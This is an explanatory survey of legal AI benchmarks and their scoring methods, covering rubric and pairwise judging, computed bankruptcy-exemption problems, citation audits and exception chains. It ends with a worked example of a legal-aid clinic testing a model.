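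An AI judge then applies the rubric. In an example from *PLawBench*, a couple divorced on paper to qualify to buy a home, went on living together and won a lottery prize. Without a rubric, the AI judge scored a fluent answer about the prize 76.5 out of 80. With the rubric, it scored the same answer 49, mainly because the answer left out a key fact and most of the relevant statutes.

To choose the judge, the team had three experts mark answers to at least a tenth of the questions and compared their marks with those of three models. The correlation between the experts' marks and those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 0.81 on case analysis, 0.72 on drafting and 0.86 on consultation, out of a maximum of 1. GPT-5.1 was just as good on the first two but scored only 0.47 on consultation, so a judge that is reliable for one kind of work may not be for another. A high correlation also doesn't rule out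 leniency, because a judge that gave every answer ten points too many would still have a correlation of 1.

### PLawBench scores

These are the percentages of available points for six of the 24 models:

| Model | Consultation | Case analysis | Drafting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
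| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2 | 65.0 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.8 | 67.2 | 53.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 41.7 | 17.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-5.2's first place depends on the weights used in the overall score, which are 2 for consultation, 5 for case analysis and 3 for drafting. *PLawBench* describes these weights as reflecting the number of questions, but the three tasks have 60, 750 and 40 questions respectively. If every question counted equally, Claude Opus 4.5 would lead with 67.8 and GPT-5.2 would have 67.4.

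GPT-5.2's drafting score also appears to be wrong. For the other 23 models, this score is the average of the scores for plaintiffs' and defendants' documents. GPT-5.2's scores for these are 58.3 and 63.4, which average 60.8, but its drafting score is given as 68.6. If the two document scores are right, its overall score drops to 67.3, just below GPT-5's.

Gemini 3 Pro marked its own answers, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, helped build the benchmark. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor the Qwen model came first, but either could still have had a small advantage.

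The separate parts of the case-analysis score are more informative than the total, because nearly every model did well on facts and badly on statutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best statute score, at only 53.6, and scored 83.6 on facts and 65.5 on reasoning. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored higher on facts (90.0) but much lower on reasoning (44.8) and statutes (23.8). Since the prompt contains the facts, a small model can restate them without working out what they imply.

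Some of the errors would be serious in a law office. Several models cited repealed versions of statutes. When drafting for plaintiffs, models tended to do what the client wanted even if the client had no right to sue or had picked the wrong court. All but one of the 24 models scored lower on plaintiffs' documents than on defendants'.

### Do rubrics and direct comparisons agree?

An expert can compare two answers and say which is better instead of scoring each against a rubric. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 30 assignments of the kind large US law firms handle, such as drafting a reply brief or revising an indemnification clause.

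The researchers needed answers whose quality they knew in advance, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each assignment, varying in areas such as precision and depth of analysis. The differences were deliberately subtle. When GPT-5.4 compared excellent answers with good ones, it chose the excellent one only 69 times out of 100.

Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers. On any one assignment, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs, but never did both. The study therefore doesn't measure how often the same lawyer reaches the same verdict by both methods. It measures how well each method recovers the intended order:

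| | Rubric | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that put the higher level first (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

After pooling, the comparisons nearly always ranked the answers in the intended order, while the rubric scores were almost unrelated to that order. The two methods must have ranked the answers differently on many assignments.

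The increase from 66.9% to 0.91 comes from combining many judgements, about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each assignment. If each lawyer is right two times in three and their errors are independent, the majority of 17 is right more than 90% of the time. Adding more lawyers helps less when a rubric's criteria don't capture the difference in quality. Two answers from different levels earned the same points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time.

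This is weaker evidence against rubrics than it appears, because the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The rate at which lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The team estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the comparison method's advantage over chance. Longer legal answers may be better because they can cover more exceptions, but a lawyer in a hurry may also favour an answer just because it is longer.

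The rubrics may still be good enough for comparing different models. Here they had to separate three fairly good answers by the same model. The models compared in a benchmark such as PLawBench differ much more, so a checklist of required points should separate GPT-5 from GPT-4o even if it can't separate good work from excellent work. A rubric also shows what an answer lacks, which a preference between answers doesn't.

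AI judges had more trouble with these subtle differences. The rankings from GPT-5.4's rubric scores had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from the lawyers' rubric scores. For direct comparisons, the average was 0.38. Both figures are far below the correlations PLawBench reports for its judge, but PLawBench's correlations compare marks across many answers, while these compare the order of just three quality levels.

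### Vendors' tests and current rankings

The 30 assignments come from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 owned by Harvey, which employs one of the paper's authors. Harvey sells AI software to law firms, and Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Harvey's strategic evolution* (2026) that it is building a platform and an ecosystem, not just a legal chatbot. Harvey therefore benefits if lawyers trust its benchmark and treat it as the standard. The study's main result doesn't obviously serve that interest, however, because the rubrics that did badly were Harvey's own.

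Harvey also has a benchmark for AI agents, which carry out assignments over many steps. In October 2026, xAI's Grok 4.7 took first place on one version, LAB-AA v1.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to DoNews' *Grok 4.7 在 Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 上排名第一*. A single material hallucination, meaning an invented fact or source that matters to the result, makes the score for the whole assignment zero.

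If each statement a model writes has an independent 1% chance of containing an invention, a 50-statement memo would be free of inventions only about 60% of the time. Under a rubric like PLawBench's, the same model would lose just a few points. The harsher rule is closer to how a court would treat a brief with one invented case, but it makes the score depend heavily on whether the marker recognises every invention and correctly decides which ones are material.

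Models also score much lower on tests of practical help than on LegalBench, where the top model has 88.56% on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first source of help for people with civil legal problems. A tenant facing eviction, for example, may need the address of a legal-aid office more than an accurate account of landlord-tenant law. The models were better at explaining the law than at directing people to local services, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*.

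### OpenExempt: problems with computed answers

All these tests depend on someone's judgement of an answer. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using an area of law in which a program can work out the correct result. When people in the United States file for bankruptcy, exemption laws let them protect some property from their creditors, such as up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. Each state has its own list of exemptions, and some states let residents use the federal list instead. Where a person lived during the 730 days before filing determines which state's list applies.

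The team encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states: Arizona, Illinois, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The model reads the statutory text of each exemption, and the program uses a structured record of the same rule. The record includes the dollar limit for a single person and for a married couple, any limit per item, and how many items the exemption covers. It also includes links between exemptions, such as when claiming one rules out another or when a person can transfer the unused part of one to another. Experts labelled each of more than 500 possessions with every exemption that could apply to it.

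The program makes each problem by picking a family, a filing date, a history of addresses and some possessions, and inserting them into sentence templates. Language models suggested the wording of these templates, and a legal professional checked them. A solver then searches for the legally valid assignment of exemptions that protects the most property.

Here is a small invented case. Dana has always lived in one state, which allows the federal list. She owns a delivery van worth $4,000 and a motorcycle worth $3,000. Suppose the two lists contain only these rules:

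- **Federal list:** up to $4,450 in one motor vehicle, and up to $2,500 in tools of the trade, including work vehicles.
- **State list:** up to $5,000 in motor vehicles in total.

OpenExempt has five tasks, each of which depends on the ones before it:

| Task | Answer for Dana |
|---|---|
| Which lists may she use? | Either one, but not both together |
| Which exemptions fit each item? | The van fits all three. The motorcycle fits the two for vehicles |
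| How much could each exemption protect, taking each item separately? | Van: $4,000 as a vehicle, $2,500 as a tool, $4,000 under state law. Motorcycle: $3,000 under either vehicle rule |
| What is the smallest amount left unprotected? | Federal list: $1,500. State list: $2,000 |
| What is the best plan? | Use the federal list. Claim the van as a tool ($2,500) and the motorcycle as the vehicle ($3,000) |

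Dana does better by protecting only part of the van. Claiming it as the federal motor vehicle would protect all of it, but would leave no federal exemption for the motorcycle, and she would lose $3,000.

The solver avoids checking every possible plan. Once it has found the plan that protects $5,500, it can drop any plan that starts by claiming the van as the federal vehicle, because such a plan can't protect more than $4,000. With two items this saves little, but with eight items and several overlapping exemptions there are far more plans to consider.

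### Where the models fail

The published benchmark has 9,765 of these problems in nine suites. Three suites cover general ability at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, and six vary one source of difficulty at a time. Servantez and colleagues presented the results for 13 models at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing. These are the F1 scores of five models on the last task, finding the best plan:

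| Model | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| o3 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The top three models score almost the same on the basic problems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by more than ten points on the advanced ones. A benchmark with only the basic problems would not have shown this difference. All 13 models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

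The suites that vary one thing at a time help show where models go wrong. Adding possessions affected the best models less than one might expect. Going from two to eight possessions lowered GPT-5's score for the best plan by 0.03, but lowered Llama 4 Scout's by 0.35. Llama 4 Scout lost only 0.06 on matching single items to exemptions, so its main difficulty was dividing limited exemptions among items.

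Scores fell more sharply as the number of addresses grew. Models trained to reason at length were nearly perfect at finding the right lists when a person had lived in one place, and did only slightly worse with two. The largest drop came at four places, where each of these models lost at least 0.145. A fifth place usually lowered their scores by only a few more points.

Some problems include irrelevant statements. In one, a couple have moved from Arizona to Wisconsin, and one of them then spends 28 days back in Arizona on a boating course, which doesn't change where they live for legal purposes. Another statement describes a savings account that has a debtor's name on it but holds money belonging to a 14-year-old nephew. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly ignored such statements on the first four tasks, which were simpler, but on the long final task the same statements substantially lowered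 the scores of all the reasoning models.

Giving models the correct answers to earlier steps usually helped, but four of the six reasoning models got worse at calculating the unprotected amount when the prompt told them which exemptions fitted each item or how much each could protect. Servantez and colleagues suspect that training has accustomed these models to working through a problem from the start. Whatever the reason, when a benchmark tests the steps of legal reasoning separately and supplies the earlier answers, a model's score on one step may not show how well it performs that step as part of a whole problem.

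### Right answer, wrong article

OpenExempt checks each step of the reasoning, but most legal benchmarks check only the last. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) examines what is missed by checking only the last step, using 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exam. For each question, Liao had the correct option and the governing article of law, taken from two commercial answer guides and checked against the official database of statutes.

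Four models answered each question five times. The prompt told them to reason step by step and said nothing about citing the law. They usually cited articles anyway, and a program compared their citations with the governing article. These are the results for the 120 criminal-law questions, as percentages of responses:

| Model | Right answer, right article | Right answer, article missing | Wrong answer, right article | Both wrong |
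|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |

Qwen got both the answer and the article right about twice as often as Gemma, but an ordinary benchmark would add the first two columns and give the models similar scores of 69% and 64%. The mismatch between answers and articles was worse in civil law, where 33% to 63% of responses gave the right answer without the governing article.

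Some of those responses cited no law, which is hardly an error when the prompt didn't require citations. But in 18% to 41% of all responses, depending on the model and the area of law, the answer was right and the only articles cited were ones other than the governing article. On one question, governed by Article 1146 of the Civil Code, Gemma chose the correct option all five times but never mentioned that article. It cited three others each time, and these mostly changed from one response to the next.

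A second experiment suggests that citing an article often had little effect on the models' answers. Liao added a sentence to the prompt that allowed the models to leave out the article number if they were unsure. On civil-law questions, three of the four models had cited an article in 71% to 90% of responses. With the added sentence, they did so in about 5%, and their accuracy changed by less than one point.

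The models' reasoning may still have been correct. A model could apply a rule correctly but give the wrong number for it, as many lawyers do. More than one article can be relevant, but the program accepted only the one in the answer key. A model can also answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating three options without identifying the governing rule, so the mismatch may be smaller when models write full answers. None of the four was among the strongest models of August 2026. But a reader who relies on the citation to check the answer would be misled in all these cases.

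The opposite mismatch, in which a model cites the right article but gives the wrong answer, is easier to interpret because the model has probably found the rule and misapplied it. LegalBench uses separate tasks to distinguish recalling a rule from applying it, while Liao's method helps distinguish them within a single response.

### Chains of exceptions

Many laws have the form "A is required, unless B, unless C". Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, wrote 225 test cases to see whether models follow such rules. Of these, 99 concern UK citizenship requirements, 58 an invented building-insurance policy and 68 an invented law on spacecraft crews. The spacecraft law has this chain:

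1. A crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
2. People aged 60 or over are exempt.
3. That exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies under the fourth rule. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this person every time. It got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, and in all seven errors it rejected someone who qualified. It got none of those seven right in ten further attempts at each, so the errors weren't random. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right.

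The researchers then tried a prompt that told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now also accepted 20 people who didn't qualify. The number of correct answers dropped from 61 to 44.

By April most of the original errors had disappeared. With the original prompt and under the same model name, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67 out of 68. GPT-5.4 missed two insurance cases in March and none in April, even with 16 cases added. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft cases. Simpson and colleagues conclude that a firm can't assume a model will stay as accurate as it was when the firm tested it. They then wrote 20 harder insurance cases, on which four setups of the leading models scored between 18 and 20. By then, long chains of exceptions caused occasional errors but no general collapse in accuracy.

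Aethis employees wrote the paper, and the company sells a competing approach in which a language model translates the law into formal rules and a conventional program applies them. This system scored 100% on the 225 cases, which was guaranteed because the rules it ran also defined the correct answers.

A fairer test used 949 questions from nine LegalBench tasks, whose correct answers came from outside the company. Aethis's system got 94.8% right, compared with 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the six tasks the researchers picked at random, its lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

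GPT-5.4 scored only 62.7% on the same questions, largely because of the prompt. On one contract task, LegalBench's standard prompt with worked examples led it to answer "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses. Removing the examples raised its accuracy from 54% to 93% on the half of the clauses used for the comparison.

A model can answer a yes/no question about an exception correctly for the wrong reason, as it can with a bar exam question. Suppose a 65-year-old with 1,200 hours and no licence applies for an orbital mission. She qualifies because of her hours. A model that fails to apply the rule about orbital missions will also answer that she qualifies, but because of her age. Changing her hours to 700 exposes the error, because she no longer qualifies but the model will still answer that she does. Pairs of cases like these show more about a model's reasoning than either case does alone, and a program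 can generate as many as researchers need.

### What each design costs

Rubrics are expensive to write and to apply. Yang and colleagues value the 242 hours that lawyers spent judging 30 assignments at about $48,500, although some of the lawyers worked for free. At the same rate, judging PLawBench's 850 questions as thoroughly would cost about $1.4 million, and each new model would add to the cost. AI judges remove most of that expense, but somebody has to check them against human experts for every kind of task, as GPT-5.1's weak result on consultation shows.

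Private tests such as the full BigLaw Bench give some protection against contamination, since developers can't easily train on questions they have never seen, but they also make mistakes harder for outsiders to find. PLawBench reports the parts of GPT-5.2's drafting score as well as the total, so anyone can see that they don't add up. When a vendor publishes only a ranking, readers have to trust that the company has checked its results. Harvey's decision to release 30 of its 100 assignments is a reasonable compromise, though developers may train future models on those 30.

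Generated problems, by contrast, require most of the human work at the start. Adding a sixth state to OpenExempt would mean encoding its statutes and labelling more than 500 possessions again, but after that each new problem would take almost no work, and nobody would have to mark the answers. But the solver still depends on human judgement, so if an expert labelled a possession wrongly, the answer key could be wrong in every case that included it.

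Liao's audit requires the least work of these methods because it adds a citation check to existing questions. It works best for laws arranged in numbered articles. In a common-law system, several precedents may support the same point, so the answer key would need to list the acceptable authorities for each question.

Narrow coverage is the hardest of these drawbacks to reduce. Servantez and colleagues left out exemptions that depend on a subjective standard, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", so that each problem would have one correct answer. Lawyers and creditors argue about such phrases. Graders using a rubric can give credit for a good argument on either side, but scoring with a solver requires a correct answer that is fixed in advance.

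## What a shared vocabulary offers developers and lawyers

People use benchmark scores to make decisions, such as which model a law firm should buy or what a developer should fix next. Guha and colleagues think this is harder than it needs to be because lawyers and developers describe legal work in different words. They intend LegalBench's types of reasoning to give both groups "a common vocabulary".

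A shared vocabulary helps lawyers because they already know the terms. They will have to supervise the models and choose what to use them for, and a lawyer who reads that a model is weak at rule-recall can compare that with what they would expect of a colleague. Separate scores show developers which kinds of task need more work and how a change in training affects each kind. Guha and colleagues consider this especially useful in law, where researchers still disagree about how best to adapt models.

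In the 2022 prototype, Guha and colleagues used the IRAC steps and put everything else under "classification tasks". They later replaced this computer scientist's term with "interpretation" and "rhetorical understanding". They also hoped the categories would support "higher level conclusions" about which types of task language models do well. That claim needs more evidence than the claim that lawyers know the words.

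### Describing, diagnosing and predicting

The simplest use of a term such as "rule-recall" is to describe a task, which only requires people to apply the term in the same way. Researchers could check this by giving several lawyers LegalBench's tasks without the labels and counting how often they choose the same type. They would probably agree on most tasks, but perhaps not on the one where a model decides whether a tax provision applies to Alice, which LegalBench counts as interpretation.

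A developer may also use "rule-recall" as a diagnosis, meaning that a model gives wrong answers because it can't recall the rules. A low rule-recall score isn't enough to show this, since the model may have misread the questions or answered in a form that the marking program couldn't process. The best test is to add the rule to the prompt and change nothing else. If the errors disappear, the missing rule was probably the cause.

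The most ambitious use of a shared vocabulary is to predict how a model will perform on new work. A law firm that reads that a model is good at issue-spotting wants to know how it will do on the firm's own files, which aren't in any benchmark. The label helps with this only if scores on some issue-spotting tasks predict scores on other issue-spotting tasks better than the model's overall score does. Otherwise the firm could ignore the task types and buy the model with the highest average.

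### How researchers use the types

In an appendix to the *Thomson* report, Chen and colleagues list five types of LegalBench task, with the number of tasks and questions in each. They explain "Rule" as applying legal rules, but LegalBench's rule-recall tasks test whether a model knows them. A reader who relied on that explanation could mistake a model that recalls rules well for one that applies them well.

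The total LegalBench scores in the report's main tables raise a question that the types could help answer. Thomson Reuters started from open Qwen models and trained them further:

| Model | Large version | Small version |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 78.8 | 80.3 |
| Snowdon, retrained to change its values | 82.8 | 80.9 |
| Thomson, trained for professional work | 82.3 | 79.9 |

The large Snowdon model gained 4.0 points, although its retraining was meant to change its values, not to teach it law. The large Thomson model gained 3.5. The small Thomson model lost 0.4, even though its average across all the report's legal tests rose by 2.5. Retraining may have changed how well the models followed instructions. Similar gains in every type would fit that explanation, while a gain mostly in rule-recall would suggest that a model had learned more law. Guha and colleagues wanted separate scores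 to help answer questions like this.

Chen and colleagues group their other legal tests under headings such as summarisation, classification and contract understanding, most of which describe a task or a form of answer. Thomson Reuters sells to lawyers, so these headings are some evidence that IRAC isn't the only vocabulary that suits lawyers.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, used the types to choose a sample. They studied methods for estimating how likely a model's answer is to be correct. For the legal part, they sorted LegalBench's tasks by type and drew a quarter of each type at random, up to a maximum of five. They ended up with 15 tasks and 21,167 questions, which break down as follows:

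| Type | Tasks | Questions | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-recall | 1 | 9,306 | 44% |
| Issue-spotting | 4 | 5,166 | 24% |
| Interpretation | 5 | 4,614 | 22% |
| Rhetorical understanding | 1 | 1,337 | 6% |
| Rule-conclusion | 4 | 744 | 4% |

The maximum of five reduced interpretation's share to a third of these tasks, from almost three quarters in LegalBench. But the number of questions per task is still very uneven. The only rule-recall task, on citizenship law, and the task on forum posts about housing together supply 65% of the questions. The main results treat LegalBench as one dataset, so their findings about legal reasoning mostly concern yes/no questions on those two subjects. Drawing 50 questions from each task, the number in the smallest, would have avoided this.

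### Do scores within a type move together?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether models' scores correlate more strongly across LegalBench tasks of the same type than across tasks of different types. Until someone does, there is little reason to rely on the types to predict a model's performance.

*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of legal questions. It compared six models' scores on 1,000 bar-exam questions with their scores on 240 logic and probability puzzles, and concluded that ability in one area carried over to the other only to a limited extent. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. It also compares law with general reasoning rather than one type of legal reasoning with another.

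*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a problem that anyone who attempts the missing study will face. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain many scores. When applied to language models, it tends to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects the models' size. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 50, 65 and 80 on issue-spotting and 40, 55 and 70 on rule-recall. The scores on the two tasks correlate perfectly, but this may show only that larger models are better at both.

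Kearns's method accounts for how a model's size affects each ability and for measurement error in each score. On a large set of general benchmark results, it predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than methods based on size alone or on simple summaries of past scores.

A simpler check for LegalBench would be to leave out one task and predict each model's score on it twice, first from the model's average on all the other tasks and then from its average on the others of the same type. If the second prediction is no better, knowing the task's type adds nothing. The check should also leave out every other task from the same source, because tasks built from the same forum posts are bound to resemble each other. For issue-spotting, that would leave only the lobbying task, so LegalBench can't test that type well.

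There is some indirect evidence from a benchmark with other categories. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pub-LawBench*, a benchmark of legal help for the public, separate tasks of legal understanding from tasks of legal reasoning. They ran three models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. These are the changes in score, in points:

| Task | Category | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
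|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese criminal cases | Understanding | +15.6 | +28.7 | +42.9 |
| Types of contract provision | Understanding | +23.3 | +39.4 | +11.6 |
| Unfair terms of service | Understanding | +5.6 | +6.5 | −17.6 |
| Holdings of US cases | Reasoning | −4.0 | −7.0 | −1.3 |
| Case law and entailment | Reasoning | −2.4 | −6.7 | −3.7 |

Eight of the nine understanding scores rose and all six reasoning scores fell, so the categories seem informative. For the first four tasks, which use accuracy, the starting score explains the changes even better. All four scores that started above 80% fell, and all eight that started at 75% or below rose. A developer who concluded that the instruction improves understanding and harms reasoning could be wrong, because it may simply have helped where a model was doing badly.

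### A legal-aid clinic chooses a model

Suppose a US legal-aid clinic wants a model to sort enquiries by area of law and draft first answers for a lawyer to check. A typical enquiry, an example from Zheng and colleagues, is from a tenant whose heater has been broken for weeks and whose landlord ignores them. The tenant wants to know whether it is all right to stop paying rent until the heater works.

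The reasoning types help the clinic divide up the job and look for suitable tests:

| Part of the job | Type | Closest tests | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| See that this is a housing problem | Issue-spotting | The Learned Hands forum posts | Urgency, and the clinic's own categories |
| Know the law on repairs and rent | Rule-recall | No task devoted to housing law | The state's current rules |
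| Decide whether the tenant may withhold rent | Rule-conclusion and rule-application | Twelve tasks, none on housing | Missing or disputed facts |
| Read the lease | Interpretation | `consumer_contracts_qa` | Leases and court notices |
| Find out what the tenant hasn't mentioned | None | SG-LegalClarify and PLawBench | US law |
| Tell the tenant what to do next | None | Pub-LawBench | Whether the tenant could follow the advice |

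The forum posts match the sorting well, and the clinic could use those scores to rule out weak models. The match for the drafting is much worse, and no type covers two important parts of the job.

About three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). These people often leave out important facts, bury them in a long story or start from a mistaken idea of the law. Part of a lawyer's work is to turn such a story into a clear legal question, which most benchmarks already provide. Lou and Shin therefore regard benchmark scores as an upper bound on how well a model would help someone without a lawyer. When they altered a sample of LEXam questions in two ways typical of people without lawyers, all three models they tested did worse.

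LegalBench's forum posts are in the public's own words, so Lou and Shin are wrong that every legal benchmark they know of uses questions that lawyers have tidied up. But a model only has to classify those posts, not answer them, so their criticism still applies to the clinic's drafting.

The clinic therefore needs a small test of its own. It could draw 200 past enquiries at random, including some that it turned away, and keep the clients' wording but remove their names. It would have to check that confidentiality rules allow it to send them to the model's provider. Two staff members would then separately record the area of law, any deadline and any missing facts for each enquiry, and settle their disagreements before they see the model's answers.

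When checking the sorting, the clinic should assess urgent enquiries separately, such as one from a tenant with an eviction hearing on Friday. If 30 of the 200 enquiries are urgent and the model catches 27, its success rate is 90%. With only 30 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%, so it would be worth adding urgent cases from older files.

For the drafting, the clinic could run 60 enquiries in four versions. The model would get either the client's own message or a lawyer's summary of the full facts, with or without the relevant state rule. A lawyer who doesn't know which version produced a draft would mark whether it is good enough to send. The results might look like this:

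| What the model received | Good drafts without the rule | Good drafts with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Client's own message | 33 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Lawyer's summary | 39 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

Adding only the rule produces 9 more good drafts, adding only the summary produces 6 more, and adding both produces 21 more. The clinic could add a page of current state rules to the prompt and have a volunteer collect the missing facts before the model writes. In the other 6 cases, the model had the rule and the facts and still wrote a bad draft, so the problem is probably in how it applied the rule or in the writing. The clinic could not have learned what to fix from the figure of 33 out of 60 alone.

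The reviewing lawyer should also count dangerous mistakes separately. A draft that tells the tenant simply to stop paying could lead to an eviction. Even if none of 60 drafts contains such a mistake, the true rate could be as high as 5%, so a lawyer should keep reading every draft. Automatic confidence scores can't yet replace that review. The best method that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

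If the clinic later lets the model reply to people directly, it will need further tests. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) examines whether chatbots cross the line that US courts have drawn between legal information and legal advice. It notes that LegalBench isn't presented as establishing broad legal competence or safety, and that many benchmarks use single prompts, although people have longer conversations with chatbots. The clinic should therefore include follow-up messages in its tests. It should also repeat the tests from time to time, since a model can change under the same name.

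### When a familiar word misleads

The shared vocabulary uses American terms, which, as Hu and colleagues point out, fit civil-law systems less naturally. A short glossary may be enough for describing tasks, but a German developer diagnosing a model's weaknesses would want a separate score for definitions, which German law students learn as a separate step.

A task that needs several skills is also hard to put under one label. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity jurisdiction tasks require both arithmetic and logic. A model that adds $57,000 and $16,000 incorrectly may fail even if it applies the law correctly. A developer could replace the amounts with round numbers and see whether the errors disappear. LegalBench could also list each task's other skills beside its main type.

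A more serious risk is that lawyers will read too much into a familiar word. A lawyer who hears that a model is good at issue-spotting may think it can find every legal problem in a long set of facts. LegalBench's housing task would require only the answer "Yes" for the tenant's message about the heater. If Guha and colleagues had called this "topic labelling", a lawyer would probably have asked what it involved. The mistaken explanation of "Rule" in the *Thomson* report suggests that even people who train legal models can misread the terms. Publishing a typical question next to each score would help more than inventing new names.

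### What members of the public need

Zheng and colleagues object instead that existing benchmarks mostly measure what lawyers value. The tenant with the broken heater has little use for a term like "constructive eviction". In their example, a useful answer tells the tenant to send the landlord a written notice with a seven-day deadline, and to pay the rent into escrow instead of withholding it.

Pub-LawBench has nine question-answering tasks and four drafting tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested 17 models and scored the drafts on three qualities besides the usual metrics: whether they cover the main points, whether they are legally sound and whether they have a usable structure. For the first, GPT-4o lists the key points of a reference answer and checks how many of them are in the draft. A draft with four out of five gets 80%. The next table compares this score with BERTScore, a standard measure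 of similarity to the reference text, averaged over the same four tasks:

| Model | BERTScore | Key points covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 75.7 | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3 | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 81.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 scores more than six points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on similarity but almost 19 points lower on key points, so the clinic's choice could depend on which quality it measures. The key-point score is biased towards long drafts because it does not penalise irrelevant text.

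Zheng and colleagues make a good case for public-oriented tests, but their benchmark is only partly one. Some of its questions come from China's exam for lawyers, and one drafting task is to write a court's verdict. The prompt includes an instruction to use a professional legal style, and a high density of legal terms raises the score for legal soundness. Most tenants need the opposite. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with those of human experts on 100 responses. The correlations were above 0.9, but GPT-4o's average mark was higher than the experts' on every measure. The researchers didn't check the marks against the judgement of ordinary readers. A more direct test would be whether people without legal training could read an answer and say what to do next.

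The reasoning types are still useful to the clinic, because good advice requires knowing the rule and applying it correctly. The clinic needs a few more terms for the rest of the job, such as clarity, safe next steps and referral to other services.

### What the January 2026 survey recommends

Hu and colleagues make recommendations about data, methods and metrics. They want benchmarks to draw more on real legal situations, with irrelevant details and ambiguous facts, and less on exams. The clinic's enquiries, which are in the clients' own words, are an example of such material.

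They also recommend more tests of whether people can trust a model, including how fair and safe it is and how often it invents things. They note that LexEval's privacy questions don't show whether a model would protect a client's privacy. The clinic could easily test fairness as JudiFair does, by changing a client's nationality or sex where this makes no legal difference and comparing the drafts. Hu and colleagues add that members of the public often can't check an answer, so an evaluation should test whether a model recognises its limits and tells the user about them.

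Hu and colleagues want scoring to rely mainly on written answers, supplemented by choices between fixed options, because lawyers usually express their reasoning in prose. They want legal experts to write the rubrics. They are wary of ROUGE. They are also wary of AI judges, because a model that is poor at legal reasoning may not recognise good reasoning in another model's answer.

The recommendations on data and trust are easy to accept, but the one on metrics needs some qualification. The clinic's sorting is itself a choice between fixed options, and a short question with one right answer is the easiest way to find out which step a model gets wrong. Expert rubrics can also fail to distinguish good work from excellent work, as Yang and colleagues found with law-firm assignments. A developer looking for the cause of a weakness should probably start with short tasks sorted by reasoning type,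 while a clinic deciding whether to use a model should give more weight to complete answers to its own clients' questions.
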